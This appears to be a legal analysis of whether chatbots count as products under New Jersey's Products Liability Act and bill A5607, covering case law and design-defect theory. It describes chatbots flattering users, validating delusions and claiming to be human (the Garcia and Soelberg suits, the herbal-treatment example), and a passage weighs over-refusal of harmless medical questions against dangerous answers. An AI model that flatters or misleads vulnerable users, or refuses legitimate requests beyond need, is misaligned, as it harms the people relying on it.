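Section 19 excludes services, so a company could also argue that it never sells anyone a chatbot, because the user pays for access and the software stays on the company's servers. New Jersey's courts dealt with similar arguments in three cases in the 1960s, before the Act existed.

In *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing* (1965), a worker was injured when the brakes failed on a truck that his employer had rented from Hertz. Although Hertz had not sold the truck, the state Supreme Court held that a rental company puts vehicles into circulation much as a manufacturer or dealer does, and that its customers have to rely on it for their safety. Hertz's implied warranty that the truck was fit for use lasted throughout the rental. A chatbot subscription fits this reasoning well because the user never owns the software, and the company maintains it and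 can change it at any time. If an update four months into a subscription made a safe chatbot dangerous, *Cintrone* suggests that the company's obligation would still apply.

In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), by contrast, the trial court refused to hold a dentist strictly liable when a needle with a hidden defect broke in a patient's jaw during an injection. Higher courts agreed. The dentist was selling professional skill, had not put the needle on the market, and was no better able than the patient to discover the flaw. A chatbot company is closer to the needle's manufacturer because it built the software, though it might argue that it too supplies advice and uses software as the means. The dentist is more like a therapist who consults a chatbot made by someone else before advising a patient.

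Ross Barnes, the consultant who favours treating chatbots as consumer products, told Giella that a customer with bad advice "doesn't care whether it came from a person or a model". The difference matters a lot in law, even if it may not matter to customers. A customer who sues over a person's bad advice normally has to prove negligence. Product liability for chatbots would protect people better against a machine's advice than against the same advice from a professional. One justification is that a professional exercises judgment in each case, whereas a company supplies one system to millions of people and nobody reviews most of the answers.

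In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), a customer at a department store's beauty parlour suffered hair loss and a skin reaction after a permanent wave. She had paid a single price for the lotion and the beautician's work. The New Jersey Supreme Court called the transaction a hybrid of sale and service and allowed her warranty claim over the lotion. It reasoned that she would have had a claim if the store had sold her the same lotion to use at home, and that she should not lose it because an employee had applied the lotion. The court distinguished dentists and doctors, whose patients pay mainly for professional judgment. A subscription chatbot is also a hybrid, since the user pays one price for software and for the work of running, monitoring and updating it. *Newmark* suggests that the service element would not defeat a claim over a fault in the software.

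The truck, the needle and the lotion in these cases, however, were plainly physical goods, and the only dispute was over who was liable for them. A chatbot user has good answers in *Cintrone* and *Newmark* to the objection that a subscription is a service, but the cases are of little help against the objection in *Rodgers* that information is not a product, however a company supplies it.

### Garcia and the rulings on apps

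The Middle District of Florida addressed that objection in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. According to the complaint, whose allegations the court had to accept as true at that stage, Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that were often romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with his favourite character, and died by suicide.

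His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing that Character.AI was a service. Florida's law also didn't define "product", so the judge looked at how other courts had treated games, platforms and apps.

| Case | What the plaintiff blamed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Wilson* | A video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing | Not a product |
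| *James v. Meow Media* | Ideas in games, films and internet material | Not a product |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* | Facebook as a platform connecting users | More like a service; recommendation algorithm not considered |
| Social media addiction litigation | How the platforms' features worked | Could support a product claim |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* | An app that allegedly distracted a driver, who hit the plaintiff | Product |
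| *T.V. v. Grindr* | A dating app's lack of age checks and its display of the nearest users first | Product, in a recommendation the court never adopted |

The plaintiffs who succeeded had mostly complained about how an app worked, and those who failed had complained about what it expressed. The judge in *Garcia* applied the same distinction. Some of the mother's allegations concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm but were possible only because of the alleged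 design defects.

The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its chatbot writes. It works less well for human mannerisms. The characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh" and stuttered to convey nervousness, and many insisted that they were real people. The judge counted the programming of these mannerisms as design, but users encountered them as words on a screen. A company also designs a chatbot's tone, its willingness to disagree and its response to a user in distress, mostly by training the underlying model. If all of this is design, very little of what a chatbot writes remains protected.

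Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the design-focused approach from social media to AI systems. On its own, the decision is weak support for a trend, because one trial judge made it under Florida law before either side had presented evidence. According to the National Law Review, the court refused in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an appeal. A New Jersey judge would not have to follow *Garcia* but could, particularly since it relies on the same gap in the definition of "product".

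### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is contesting the same question in larger cases. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco to be coordinated before a single court. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of them. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design", a tendency to flatter and agree, would affect users' mental health. The proceeding's official title, as it appears in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product.

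In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", and that a chatbot's provider is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. *Garcia* gives the plaintiffs limited help, because a complaint about facts that ChatGPT supplied is close to a complaint about content, unless the plaintiffs can trace those answers to a fault in how OpenAI built the system.

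Another federal suit concerns Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The family says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users. The suit survived OpenAI's motion to dismiss or pause it, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. But OpenAI cited a related state case in its motion, and a judge can decide whether overlapping suits should run at once without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The family's theory would be a harder test of *Garcia* than the missing age checks were, because the alleged design flaw is a tendency to say certain kinds of things.

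### What the classification clause would settle

A5607 would spare New Jersey plaintiffs most of this argument by making chatbots products by statute in product liability actions. A company could no longer win dismissal on the ground that its chatbot was intangible, provided by subscription or free. Courts would not need Section 19 to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since they turn to a Restatement only when the legislature has left a gap. The bill could not remove the free-speech objection in *Rodgers*, which rests on the federal Constitution.

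The bill's effect on injuries that occur before it becomes effective is less certain. New Jersey courts normally apply a new statute only to later events, but they can make an exception for one that clarifies existing law. The bill's supporters have described it both as a clarification and as a new rule. EPIC wrote after the committee vote that the bill's liability system "clarifies" the status of chatbots, while the highlights published with the model bill use the word "establishes". Companies would prefer "establishes" because it implies that chatbots were not products before. They could also argue that the legislature would hardly have needed the clause if chatbots were already products.

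Classifying chatbots as products could hurt some plaintiffs. If a chatbot user attacked a neighbour, and the neighbour did not count as a "user", Section 4's special liability would not apply, but the chatbot might still be a product in the neighbour's suit. The Products Liability Act would then displace an ordinary negligence claim, and the neighbour would have to prove a defect. The classification might also help developers of other kinds of AI. For example, the maker of a program that scores loan applicants could argue that by naming chatbots, the legislature chose to exclude other software.

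Courts would still have to decide what the product is in each case. It might be the app, the underlying model, or the version that was running during the conversation. The version could matter because, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out, a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after later changes. If one company built its app on another company's model, the court's decision could determine whose product failed.

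The hardest open question is whether a chatbot's harmful statement can itself be the defect. Courts have long refused to treat the contents of books as product defects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. The court suggested that software might be different if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom gives bad information, as the book did, but it is also software that has failed at its task.

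A court could treat the sentence as evidence of a defect in the system, much as a burn is evidence that something may be wrong with a heater. In the bleach and ammonia case, the user would cite the answer and argue that the training was faulty or a filter was missing. This approach fits *Garcia* and the wording of the clause, which classifies the chatbot, not each of its answers, as a product. It would also make one bad answer among millions fairly weak proof, since even a well-designed chatbot will sometimes be wrong. If the sentence itself were the defect, the chat log would nearly prove the user's case. The court would not have to choose between these approaches if Section 4 required no defect.

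## How a defect is proved under New Jersey's Products Liability Act

If New Jersey law treated a chatbot as a product, whether because A5607 passed or because a judge accepted the argument, the Products Liability Act would govern an injured user's claim. Under the Act as it stands, the user has to prove a defect. (The Act has its own section 4, which concerns warnings and is unrelated to Section 4 of the bill.)

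### One claim and three kinds of defect

Under section 2 of the Act, headed *Liability of manufacturer or seller in product liability action* in the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2024), a manufacturer or seller is liable "only if" the claimant proves that the product was "not reasonably fit, suitable or safe for its intended purpose". The claimant can prove this by showing one of three defects. A manufacturing defect is a deviation from the manufacturer's own specifications or from otherwise identical units, a warning defect is a lack of adequate warnings or instructions, and a design defect is a flaw in the design itself.

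Section 1 of the Products Liability Act, headed *Findings; definitions* (2024), limits the Act to matters that "require clarification", so older court decisions still fill the gaps. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a plaintiff has to show a defect that was already present when the defendant gave up control of the product, and an injury from that defect to a reasonably foreseeable user. The court explained that without proof of a defect, liability would be absolute and the manufacturer would become its product's insurer.

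A chatbot's software stays on the provider's servers, so it is hard to say when the chatbot leaves the provider's control. A court might treat each update as a new release, or each conversation as a new delivery. A later date would generally help the plaintiff, because the provider would have had more safety techniques available by then.

The Act displaces separate negligence claims, so a plaintiff who fails to prove a defect cannot sue for negligence instead. According to the National Law Review's *Product Liability Claims in New Jersey*, a state appeals court held in *Green v. General Motors* that the Act also absorbs claims for implied warranty, misrepresentation and consumer fraud. Express warranty claims are an exception, but they require a specific promise. Chambers describes a recent case in which a court dismissed such a claim because the plaintiff cited only general assurances of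 safety. Advertising a chatbot as "built with safety in mind" would probably not create an express warranty, but promising that it would always give suicidal users a crisis line number might.

Some negligence claims that involve products "probably survive", according to the introduction to New Jersey Courts' model jury charges, which are template instructions that trial judges adapt to each case and read to the jury. The introduction cites a suit against the manufacturer and the installer of a fire extinguisher system. By analogy, a contractor that carelessly set up another company's chatbot for a hospital might still face a negligence claim over its own work.

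### An update that disables a crisis filter

Suppose a provider's specifications require its chatbot to show a crisis line number and stop any role-play when a message suggests the user is suicidal. An update contains a coding error that turns off this safeguard for a tenth of users, and engineers take three days to notice. During that time, a user in the affected group describes a plan to harm himself, receives no crisis line number, and is seriously hurt.

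This is a manufacturing defect, even though nothing was manufactured in the ordinary sense. The court in *O'Brien* gave the example of a mass-produced item that leaves the assembly line with a part missing. To prove the defect, the user can compare the chatbot with the provider's specifications or with the version the other nine-tenths of users had. If the error had affected everyone, he could still rely on the specifications. The provider's care is irrelevant, because a manufacturer of defective products is liable "even if those products are carefully produced". Thorough testing before the update and a quick repair afterwards would not be defences.

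The comparison is harder when a filter works only some of the time. If the provider designed its filter to catch 98 of every 100 such messages, one miss does not show that anything deviated from the specifications. The user would have to argue that the design should have been better. If the update cut the rate to 60 in 100, the filter fell below the provider's standard, but the user would also have to show that the drop caused his injury. If the old filter would have missed two of the 40 messages that the updated one misses, there is a 95 percent chance that the update was responsible for the miss. But if the rate fell only from 98 to 97, the chance would be one in three, which is too low to prove that the defect caused the injury.

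This kind of claim is therefore easier to prove against a provider with precise internal standards than against one whose only standard is that its chatbot be "helpful and safe," which gives the plaintiff little to measure against. Providers thus have a reason to keep their standards vague, although a company without any real safety standard would make a poor impression in a design case. Plaintiffs do not always need the specifications. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry & Machine Company* (1979), the New Jersey Supreme Court noted that they can also prove a defect from the circumstances or by ruling out other causes.

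### A missing warning about long conversations

Suppose instead that the chatbot works as designed, but the provider finds in testing that it becomes more likely to agree with a user's delusions after several hundred messages. On the sign-up page, the provider warns only that the chatbot can make mistakes. A user who has talked to it for weeks about an imagined conspiracy stops taking her medication and is hospitalized.

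Section 4 of the Act, headed *No liability if warning provided* (2023), sets the standard for her claim. A warning is adequate if a "reasonably prudent person" in similar circumstances would have given it. It must convey enough information about the danger and safe use, taking into account the characteristics and ordinary knowledge of the intended users. A general warning about mistakes might be adequate for a wrong date in a history answer, but it doesn't cover the effect of long conversations. If teenagers are among the intended users, the warning has to make sense to them.

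The model charge *Failure to Warn/Instruct* (2000), which the judiciary revised in 2023, requires that a warning be in a form that will effectively convey the information. A sentence in the terms of service would probably not meet this requirement. A notice that appeared during a long emotional conversation would be more likely to meet it, though a person experiencing a delusion may not take it in. Under the charge, even a perfectly designed product may need a warning.

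Under section 4 of the Act, the duty to warn also covers dangers that the company discovers or "reasonably should discover" after the product leaves its control. A chatbot provider would rarely be able to argue that it had no time to warn, because it can put a notice on every user's screen the same day, whereas a car company has to trace the owners, which can take months. Under the model charge, the defendant must prove that it could not reasonably have obtained the information early enough. Complaints from users can be sufficient to require a warning.

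New Jersey courts also presume that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning, and the defendant must produce evidence to rebut this. Evidence that the plaintiff was generally careless is not enough. The charge cites a case in which the state Supreme Court said that ignoring a doctor's advice to lose weight would not show that someone would ignore a warning about boating. But chatbot providers keep unusually detailed records. If a user had dismissed 200 reminders to take a break, each within a second, the provider could use its log to make a much stronger rebuttal than most manufacturers can.

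### A design that rewards flattery

In the third example, the provider uses user ratings and the length of conversations to train the next version of its chatbot. Users tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to flatter people. It tells a man that his plan to treat an infected leg wound with herbs is brilliant, and he loses the leg. The chatbot did what the provider's specifications called for, so the court cannot use them to identify the defect and needs a standard from outside the company.

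New Jersey's usual standard is the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. In *O'Brien*, the leading case, Gary O'Brien dove into an above-ground swimming pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. His expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool with a liner other than vinyl. The manufacturer's expert replied that the slippery surface made shallow dives safer because a diver's outstretched arms could glide along it.

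The trial judge let the jury consider only the warning, a decal reading "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. The state Supreme Court held that the jury should also have considered the design. The court listed seven factors, which apply to a flattering chatbot roughly as follows.

| Factor | The pool | A flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to users and the public | Recreation | Help with work, study and daily life, little of which depends on flattery |
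| Likelihood and seriousness of injury | Head injuries from diving into shallow water | How often users act on bad ideas that the chatbot praised, and with what result |
| Safer substitutes | No other liner in use for above-ground pools | Rival chatbots or earlier versions that disagree more readily |
| Maker's ability to remove the danger at a reasonable cost | Deeper embossing of the vinyl, larger warnings | Giving less weight to user approval in training |
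| Users' ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Not diving | Asking someone else, which is harder for isolated users |
| Users' awareness of the danger | The decal, and the visible depth | Often low, since people may take flattery for a sound opinion |
| Maker's ability to spread the loss | The price of pools, or insurance | Subscription prices, advertising or insurance |

New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, *Design Defect* (1999), says judges should give juries only the factors that matter in the case, and never the seventh. The fifth factor concerns the average user, so a chatbot provider could not defend its design by showing that a particular plaintiff was unusually gullible.

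Under the same charge, a simpler test based on what consumers expect applies only to obvious defects. The standard example, from *Suter*, is a bicycle whose brakes do not hold. A chatbot sold as a storyteller for small children might fail this test if it produced sexual material, without any weighing of risks against benefits. Flattery is a less obvious defect, and some users want it.

A plaintiff must also show that the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable. The court in *Suter* gave the example of a knife used as a toothpick, where an injury would not show that the knife was unfit. Asking a general-purpose chatbot about an infected wound is plainly foreseeable. The provider would have a better argument if a user spent hours defeating the safeguards to get a dangerous answer, but the plaintiff could still win if a careful company would have anticipated the misuse and taken steps against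 it.

### A safer version that refuses more

In practice, most design claims depend on whether the manufacturer should have used a particular safer design. Chambers reports that a complaint must allege either that the product's risks outweighed its usefulness or that a feasible and practical alternative existed. A plaintiff who has not seen how a company trained its chatbot may struggle to identify an alternative. The natural places to look are earlier versions of the chatbot and competitors' products.

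Proving a defect in a language model is particularly difficult because a change that prevents dangerous answers can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million questions about medicines each month.

| | Current version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless questions refused | 5,000 | 30,000 |

Each month, the safer version avoids 15 dangerous answers and adds 25,000 refusals. If a third of dangerous answers lead to an injury, it prevents five injuries a month. If the people it turns away ask a pharmacist instead, they are only inconvenienced, and a jury could easily find that the provider should have used the safer version. But if one in 5,000 of them goes without treatment and suffers a similar injury, the extra refusals cause five injuries, as many as the safer version prevents. If the rate is one in 25,000, the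 refusals cause one injury, and the safer version still prevents a net four.

Under the design charge, jurors must count any "diminished usefulness or diminished safety" against the alternative. Under its notes, an alternative that does not improve safety overall is not reasonable, even if it would have prevented this plaintiff's injury. A provider would therefore want evidence about the people its safer version refused to answer, which is harder to collect than evidence about dangerous answers. The plaintiff could then propose a narrower change, such as refusing only questions about doses above a known limit.

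Another question is whether the alternative would have prevented the injury. A machine guard either stops a hand or does not, but a safer model only makes a dangerous answer less likely. An alternative that cut dangerous answers from 20 to 5 would have avoided 75 percent of them, so it would probably have avoided any given one. A version that cut them to 12 would have avoided only 40 percent, so the provider could argue that the plaintiff would probably have received the dangerous answer anyway.

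Providers would also rely on *Berkoski v. Honda Motor Company*, a recent decision about a 2016 Honda CR-V that crossed the centre line (Connell Foley, *N.J. Appellate Division Issues Precedential Opinion on Manufacturers' Duties*, 2025). The plaintiff argued that the car should have had two systems available at the time, one that warns a driver who is leaving the lane and one that helps steer back. The appeals court disagreed. It wrote in its opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, that the car had working steering that allowed the driver to stay in the lane, and that it did not become unsafe just because it did not have every existing driver-assistance technology.

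A chatbot provider could likewise argue that a sound chatbot does not become defective because a competitor has a better filter. The analogy works best where the missing feature would protect users from their own mistakes, such as a reminder to take a break. It is weaker for a filter against dangerous answers, because the chatbot itself produces those answers, whereas the driver steered the Honda.

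### The defences in section 3

Section 3 of the Act, headed *Exemptions from liability* (2020), gives manufacturers and sellers three defences to design claims. None of them applies to a manufacturing defect, so the user whose crisis filter failed would not have to overcome them.

The first applies if no safer design was both practical and technically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control. An alternative counts only if it would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's expected or intended function. In *O'Brien*, the court had said that a jury could find the pool defective even if there was no other way to make the bottom. The law changed in 1987, and a manufacturer that proves there was no feasible alternative now normally wins.

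The Act does not specify how much impairment is substantial. The safer chatbot in the example refuses another 2.5 percent of medical questions, which seems too little to substantially impair a general-purpose product. Refusing every medical question would ruin a chatbot sold for health advice, but might hardly affect one sold for homework. In a 2020 New Jersey appeal over a fatal accident with an orchard tractor built in 1975, a manufacturer similarly argued that the industry did not fit roll bars to such tractors at the time because low branches could catch on the bars.

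A court can set this first defence aside only if clear and convincing evidence shows that the product is egregiously unsafe, that it has little or no usefulness, and that either ordinary users cannot be expected to know its risks or it poses a risk of serious injury to other people. ChatGPT and Claude are far too useful to meet this test, but a chatbot built only to goad people into dangerous stunts might meet it.

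The second defence covers inherent dangers that an ordinary user would recognise. The New Jersey Supreme Court interpreted it in *Roberts v. Rich Foods, Inc.* (1995). The judiciary's charge on defences, also titled *Design Defect* (1999), illustrates that interpretation with the example that an exposed, sharp blade is indispensable to a knife but not to a lawn mower. A provider could reasonably defend a claim over an ordinary factual error by arguing that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that some mistakes are inherent in how they work. That argument is weak for flattery, because a chatbot can largely do without it and users may not recognise it. The defence also excludes "equipment used in the workplace", so a court might have to decide whether that phrase covers a chatbot an employee uses on the job.

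The third defence covers an unavoidably unsafe aspect of a product that came with an adequate warning. It resembles an older rule for products such as the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but prevented a fatal disease. Providers might raise this defence because no one can build a chatbot that never gives a dangerous answer, but it would not cover errors that a feasible change would have prevented. It would also fail if the provider warned only that the chatbot "can make mistakes" and the danger was more specific.

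The provider has to prove these defences, but section 3 leaves the existing burdens of proof unchanged. According to the charge on defences, which cites *Cavanaugh v. Skil Corp.*, the plaintiff must still show at the outset that a reasonable alternative design existed. In a chatbot case, both sides would probably need experts to test different versions of the model.

### What the provider is assumed to know

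The warning test depends on what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and the design test depends on whether a safer alternative was worth its cost, even though strict liability is supposed to concern the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. The New Jersey Supreme Court worked out how strict liability relates to judgments about conduct in three cases before the legislature passed the Act.

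In *Suter*, the part-owner of a sheet-metal business was removing slag from a rolling machine when he brushed against a lever and started the rollers, which caught his hand. Experts on both sides agreed that a guard for the lever had been available when the manufacturer built the machine. The court held that, unless a design defect is self-evident, the jury should assume that the manufacturer knew of the danger and then decide whether it acted as a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have. It quoted a leading scholar's view that strict liability for design "adds little or nothing to negligence". The plaintiff's main advantage over a negligence claim is not having to prove what the manufacturer knew.

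In the asbestos case *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the court assumed that manufacturers knew even of dangers that nobody could have known about, partly to encourage safety research. It also doubted that juries could understand experts' speculation about what someone could have discovered decades earlier.

*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), decided two years later, concerned Carol Feldman, whose teeth had turned grey after her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic during infancy. The manufacturer argued that the side effect was unknown at the time. The court narrowed its earlier position by limiting the assumption to dangers that were reasonably knowable, since a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". It acknowledged that, with this limit, strict liability and negligence can be equivalent in warning cases.

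But the court made it difficult for a manufacturer to prove that it could not have known of a danger. It held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of the field, said that they may have to run tests, and put the burden of proof on them. In Feldman's case, articles about tetracyclines in the bones and teeth of animals had appeared since 1956, and eight doctors had complained to the company in 1963. The jury had found for the manufacturer, but the court sent the case back.

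*Feldman* would matter most to a provider that released a chatbot without realising how its flattery affected vulnerable users. In an ordinary negligence case, the user would have to prove that the company should have known of the danger, but under the Act the company would have to prove that neither published research nor its own tests and complaints could reasonably have revealed it. A provider with records of millions of conversations would find this hard to prove, except perhaps in the first weeks after releasing a new model. The court also suggested that manufacturers in fields affecting public health should seek information about how people use their products.

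Even if the jury treats the provider as having known that flattery was dangerous, it could still find that the provider had reduced the flattery as far as it reasonably could and had warned users about what remained. The design and warning claims would then both fail, and the injured user would recover nothing under the Act.

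## Whether Section 4 would still require proof of a defect

Section 4 of A5607 is ambiguous about whether injured users would have to prove a defect. On the narrow reading, the bill would make chatbots products and leave the rest of product law unchanged, so a user would still have to prove a defect and the provider would keep the Act's defences. On the broad reading, the bill would create a new claim in which the user has to prove only that the chatbot caused an injury, which would be absolute liability.

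### The two readings, step by step

The narrow reading depends on how Section 4 connects to the Products Liability Act:

1. Section 4 makes a chatbot a product in product liability actions.
2. The Act counts nearly any claim for harm caused by a product as a product liability action, so a user's suit under Section 4 would be one.
3. In a product liability action, a manufacturer or seller is liable "only if" the claimant proves one of the three kinds of defect.
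4. Nothing in Section 4 removes that requirement. The words on reasonable care remove only carelessness, which a product claim does not require anyway.

The broad reading treats Section 4 as complete in itself:

1. Section 4 imposes its own duty on a provider, to ensure that using its chatbot does not injure a user.
2. A provider whose chatbot has injured a user has not met that duty, however careful it was.
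3. The provider is then liable, and no defect appears among the conditions.
4. If this conflicts with the Act, Section 4 prevails because it would be the later statute and the more specific one.

Both arguments are weakest at their last step. The narrow reading assumes that silence about defects leaves the old requirement in place, while the broad reading assumes a conflict that a judge might not see. The broad reading also relies heavily on a phrase in the model bill, which makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through its chatbot. Giella's paraphrase of the New Jersey clause omits the words "any injury". If the sponsors kept them, the broad reading is considerably stronger.

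### Redundant words on either reading

Judges try to give every part of a statute some effect. If the duty already made providers pay for every injury to a user, the product classification would add almost nothing for users, who would have no reason to prove a defect. The classification would still affect non-users, such as a neighbour whom a user attacked. But it would be odd for the legislature to put a clause about products in a section about injured users mainly to affect other people.

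The narrow reading would also make most of Section 4 a restatement of law from the 1960s. New Jersey already holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care, and since *Henningsen* and *Santor* it has not required a contract between the manufacturer and the injured person. If a defect is still necessary, the duty might add something for businesses that make a chatbot available without being its manufacturer or seller, but very little for a company such as OpenAI.

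One explanation for this redundancy is that three national groups wrote the text for any state to adopt. Some states, including Virginia and North Carolina, do not recognise strict liability for products, so words that repeat New Jersey law would change the law in Virginia. A New Jersey judge could accept that explanation for the duty and the reasonable-care clause. It explains the product classification less well on the broad reading, because a provider would then have to pay for every injury to a user in any state, whether or not its chatbot is a product.

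A possible middle reading still requires a defect, but the reasonable-care clause changes how a court looks for one. Since *Feldman*, New Jersey has excused manufacturers that could not reasonably have known of a danger. A user could argue that a provider liable despite "all reasonable care" in design should not have that excuse, and that the bill restores the rule in *Beshada*, the asbestos case. This reading would give the clause some effect without removing the defect requirement. But it would revive a rule that the state Supreme Court abandoned within two years, and a legislature that meant to do that would probably have mentioned knowledge.

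### The debt to section 402A

The reasonable-care clause closely resembles Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 402A made strict liability for products standard in most of the country, and some legislatures, including those of Oregon and South Carolina, enacted it almost word for word. According to the notes in the version of the model bill that Fairplay and its partners published in January, the drafters took language from existing laws and bills where they could.

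| | Section 402A | Model bill, Section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user | "Any injury" the provider caused a user through the use of its chatbot |
| Care that is no excuse | "All possible care" in preparing and selling the product | "All reasonable care" in designing and distributing the chatbot |
| Distance that is no excuse | The user did not buy from the seller or have a contract with it | The provider did not distribute directly to the user or have a contract |

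The lower two rows match in order and content. In section 402A, the words on care mean that a seller of a defective product cannot escape liability by showing how carefully it worked, not that a seller must pay for every injury. Lawyers have understood them this way for sixty years, and a judge who recognised the source would probably read the New Jersey clause the same way. The phrase "all reasonable care" therefore does not establish absolute liability on its own.

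The top row supports the opposite conclusion. Section 402A uses the word "defective", which anyone adapting it would have seen, but the model bill does not. The drafters may have thought that classifying chatbots as products would bring in the defect requirement, or they may have dropped the requirement on purpose.

A later revision makes a simple oversight less likely. In May 2026 NetChoice publicly attacked the Illinois version as absolute liability. The June edition of the model, which Fairplay published, changed a good deal but left Section 7, the liability section, the same. It cut the limit on keeping chat logs from ten years to five and defined a "covered harm" as a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that requires urgent treatment. It also required providers to disable, for minors, any feature that creates an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The drafters could evidently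 write a standard based on unreasonable risk, but they did not put one in Section 7. However, this is evidence only of the drafters' intent, and a New Jersey court would ask what the state's legislators meant.

### A clause preserving existing defences

Both the January and June editions of the model bill include a clause preserving existing claims and defences. Neither Pizarro's reprint of the New Jersey statement nor Giella mentions an equivalent in A5607, but this is weak evidence that the sponsors left it out, because summaries of bills often skip such clauses.

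If A5607 has the clause preserving existing defences, providers would argue that they keep those in section 3 of the Act, including the defence that no practical alternative design would have been safer. That defence would be useless to them if they were liable for every injury, which would be hard to reconcile with a clause that preserves it. A user could reply that the clause preserves defences only in claims where they already exist, so this one would still be available against an ordinary design claim but not against the new claim under Section 4.

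The clause would leave the defect question open even if a court sided with the provider on this point. Proving a defect is part of the claimant's case, whereas the defendant raises defences in answer to that case. A court could therefore preserve every defence in the Act and still decide that Section 4 does not require a defect. That result would be awkward, because defences about safer designs make little sense in a claim that is not about design.

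The clause might also benefit injured people. For example, the neighbour who is not a user could cite it to keep a negligence claim that the Act would otherwise displace. The introduction to the model describes it as complementing product liability and negligence law and giving enforcers "another tool", which suggests that the old rules continue and the model adds a new claim beside them.

### How New Jersey courts fit statutes together

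New Jersey judges start with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and turn to outside evidence, such as sponsors' remarks, if those words are ambiguous, as the state Supreme Court set out in *DiProspero v. Penn* (2005). They read statutes on the same subject together where they can, and they are reluctant to find that a new statute implicitly repeals part of an old one. The broad reading requires such a repeal, because "only if" in the Products Liability Act would no longer apply to chatbots.

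Two decisions on the Consumer Fraud Act, an older New Jersey statute against deceptive selling, show when the Products Liability Act can override a claim brought under another statute. In *Sinclair v. Merck* (2008), people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx sued under both statutes. The state Supreme Court rejected the fraud claim because the case was essentially about harm from a drug, and the plaintiffs could not avoid the Products Liability Act by calling their claim fraud. In *Sun Chemical v. Fike* (2020), the court allowed a buyer of an explosion-suppression system to sue for consumer fraud over the seller's express misrepresentations. The court based both decisions on the nature of the claim, and a Section 4 claim for an injury from a chatbot is much more like the one in *Sinclair*.

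But the legislature passed the Consumer Fraud Act long before the Products Liability Act, whereas it would pass Section 4 afterward. Legislators can depart from an earlier statute, and a court must respect that choice if they make it clearly. The difficulty for users is that the legislature has an established way of doing this, which is to exclude claims expressly, as the Products Liability Act does for environmental tort actions and claims for breach of an express warranty. The accounts of A5607 mention no similar exclusion for chatbots. Instead, the official statement would make a chatbot a product "for the purposes of a product liability action", a term the Act defines.

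### What the bill's supporters have said

Supporters' remarks would matter only if a court found the text ambiguous, and they are mixed. Danielsen's phrase at the October hearing, "the liability framework", sounds like a reference to existing product law. The National Law Review's article, as excerpted on EPIC's website, says the bill would "expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims". That also fits the narrow reading, although the article's headline refers to strict liability.

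EPIC's descriptions of the provision mention harm but not defects. In a May update on the Illinois bill, EPIC listed the product classification and strict liability for harms as separate effects of the bill. In February, EPIC (2026) urged Maryland legislators to pass a similar chatbot bill, H.B. 1250, so that residents could hold providers accountable "for harm that their products do cause". Advocates tend to leave technical conditions out of short statements, so the omission proves little. But if EPIC intended absolute liability, it had good reason to tell legislators so plainly, because no ordinary consumer product is subject to it.

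### Illinois H.B. 5044

The Illinois bill came from the same model, but its sponsor changed some of the wording that matters here. The full text from the Illinois General Assembly makes chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". The grammar is poor, but the comparison with other product actions suggests that the same rules apply, including the need to prove a defect. The bill then makes a provider liable for "any injury" it causes a user and lets harmed users sue for damages, a court order and legal fees. Those provisions appear to create a complete new claim. The bill has no clause preserving existing defences.

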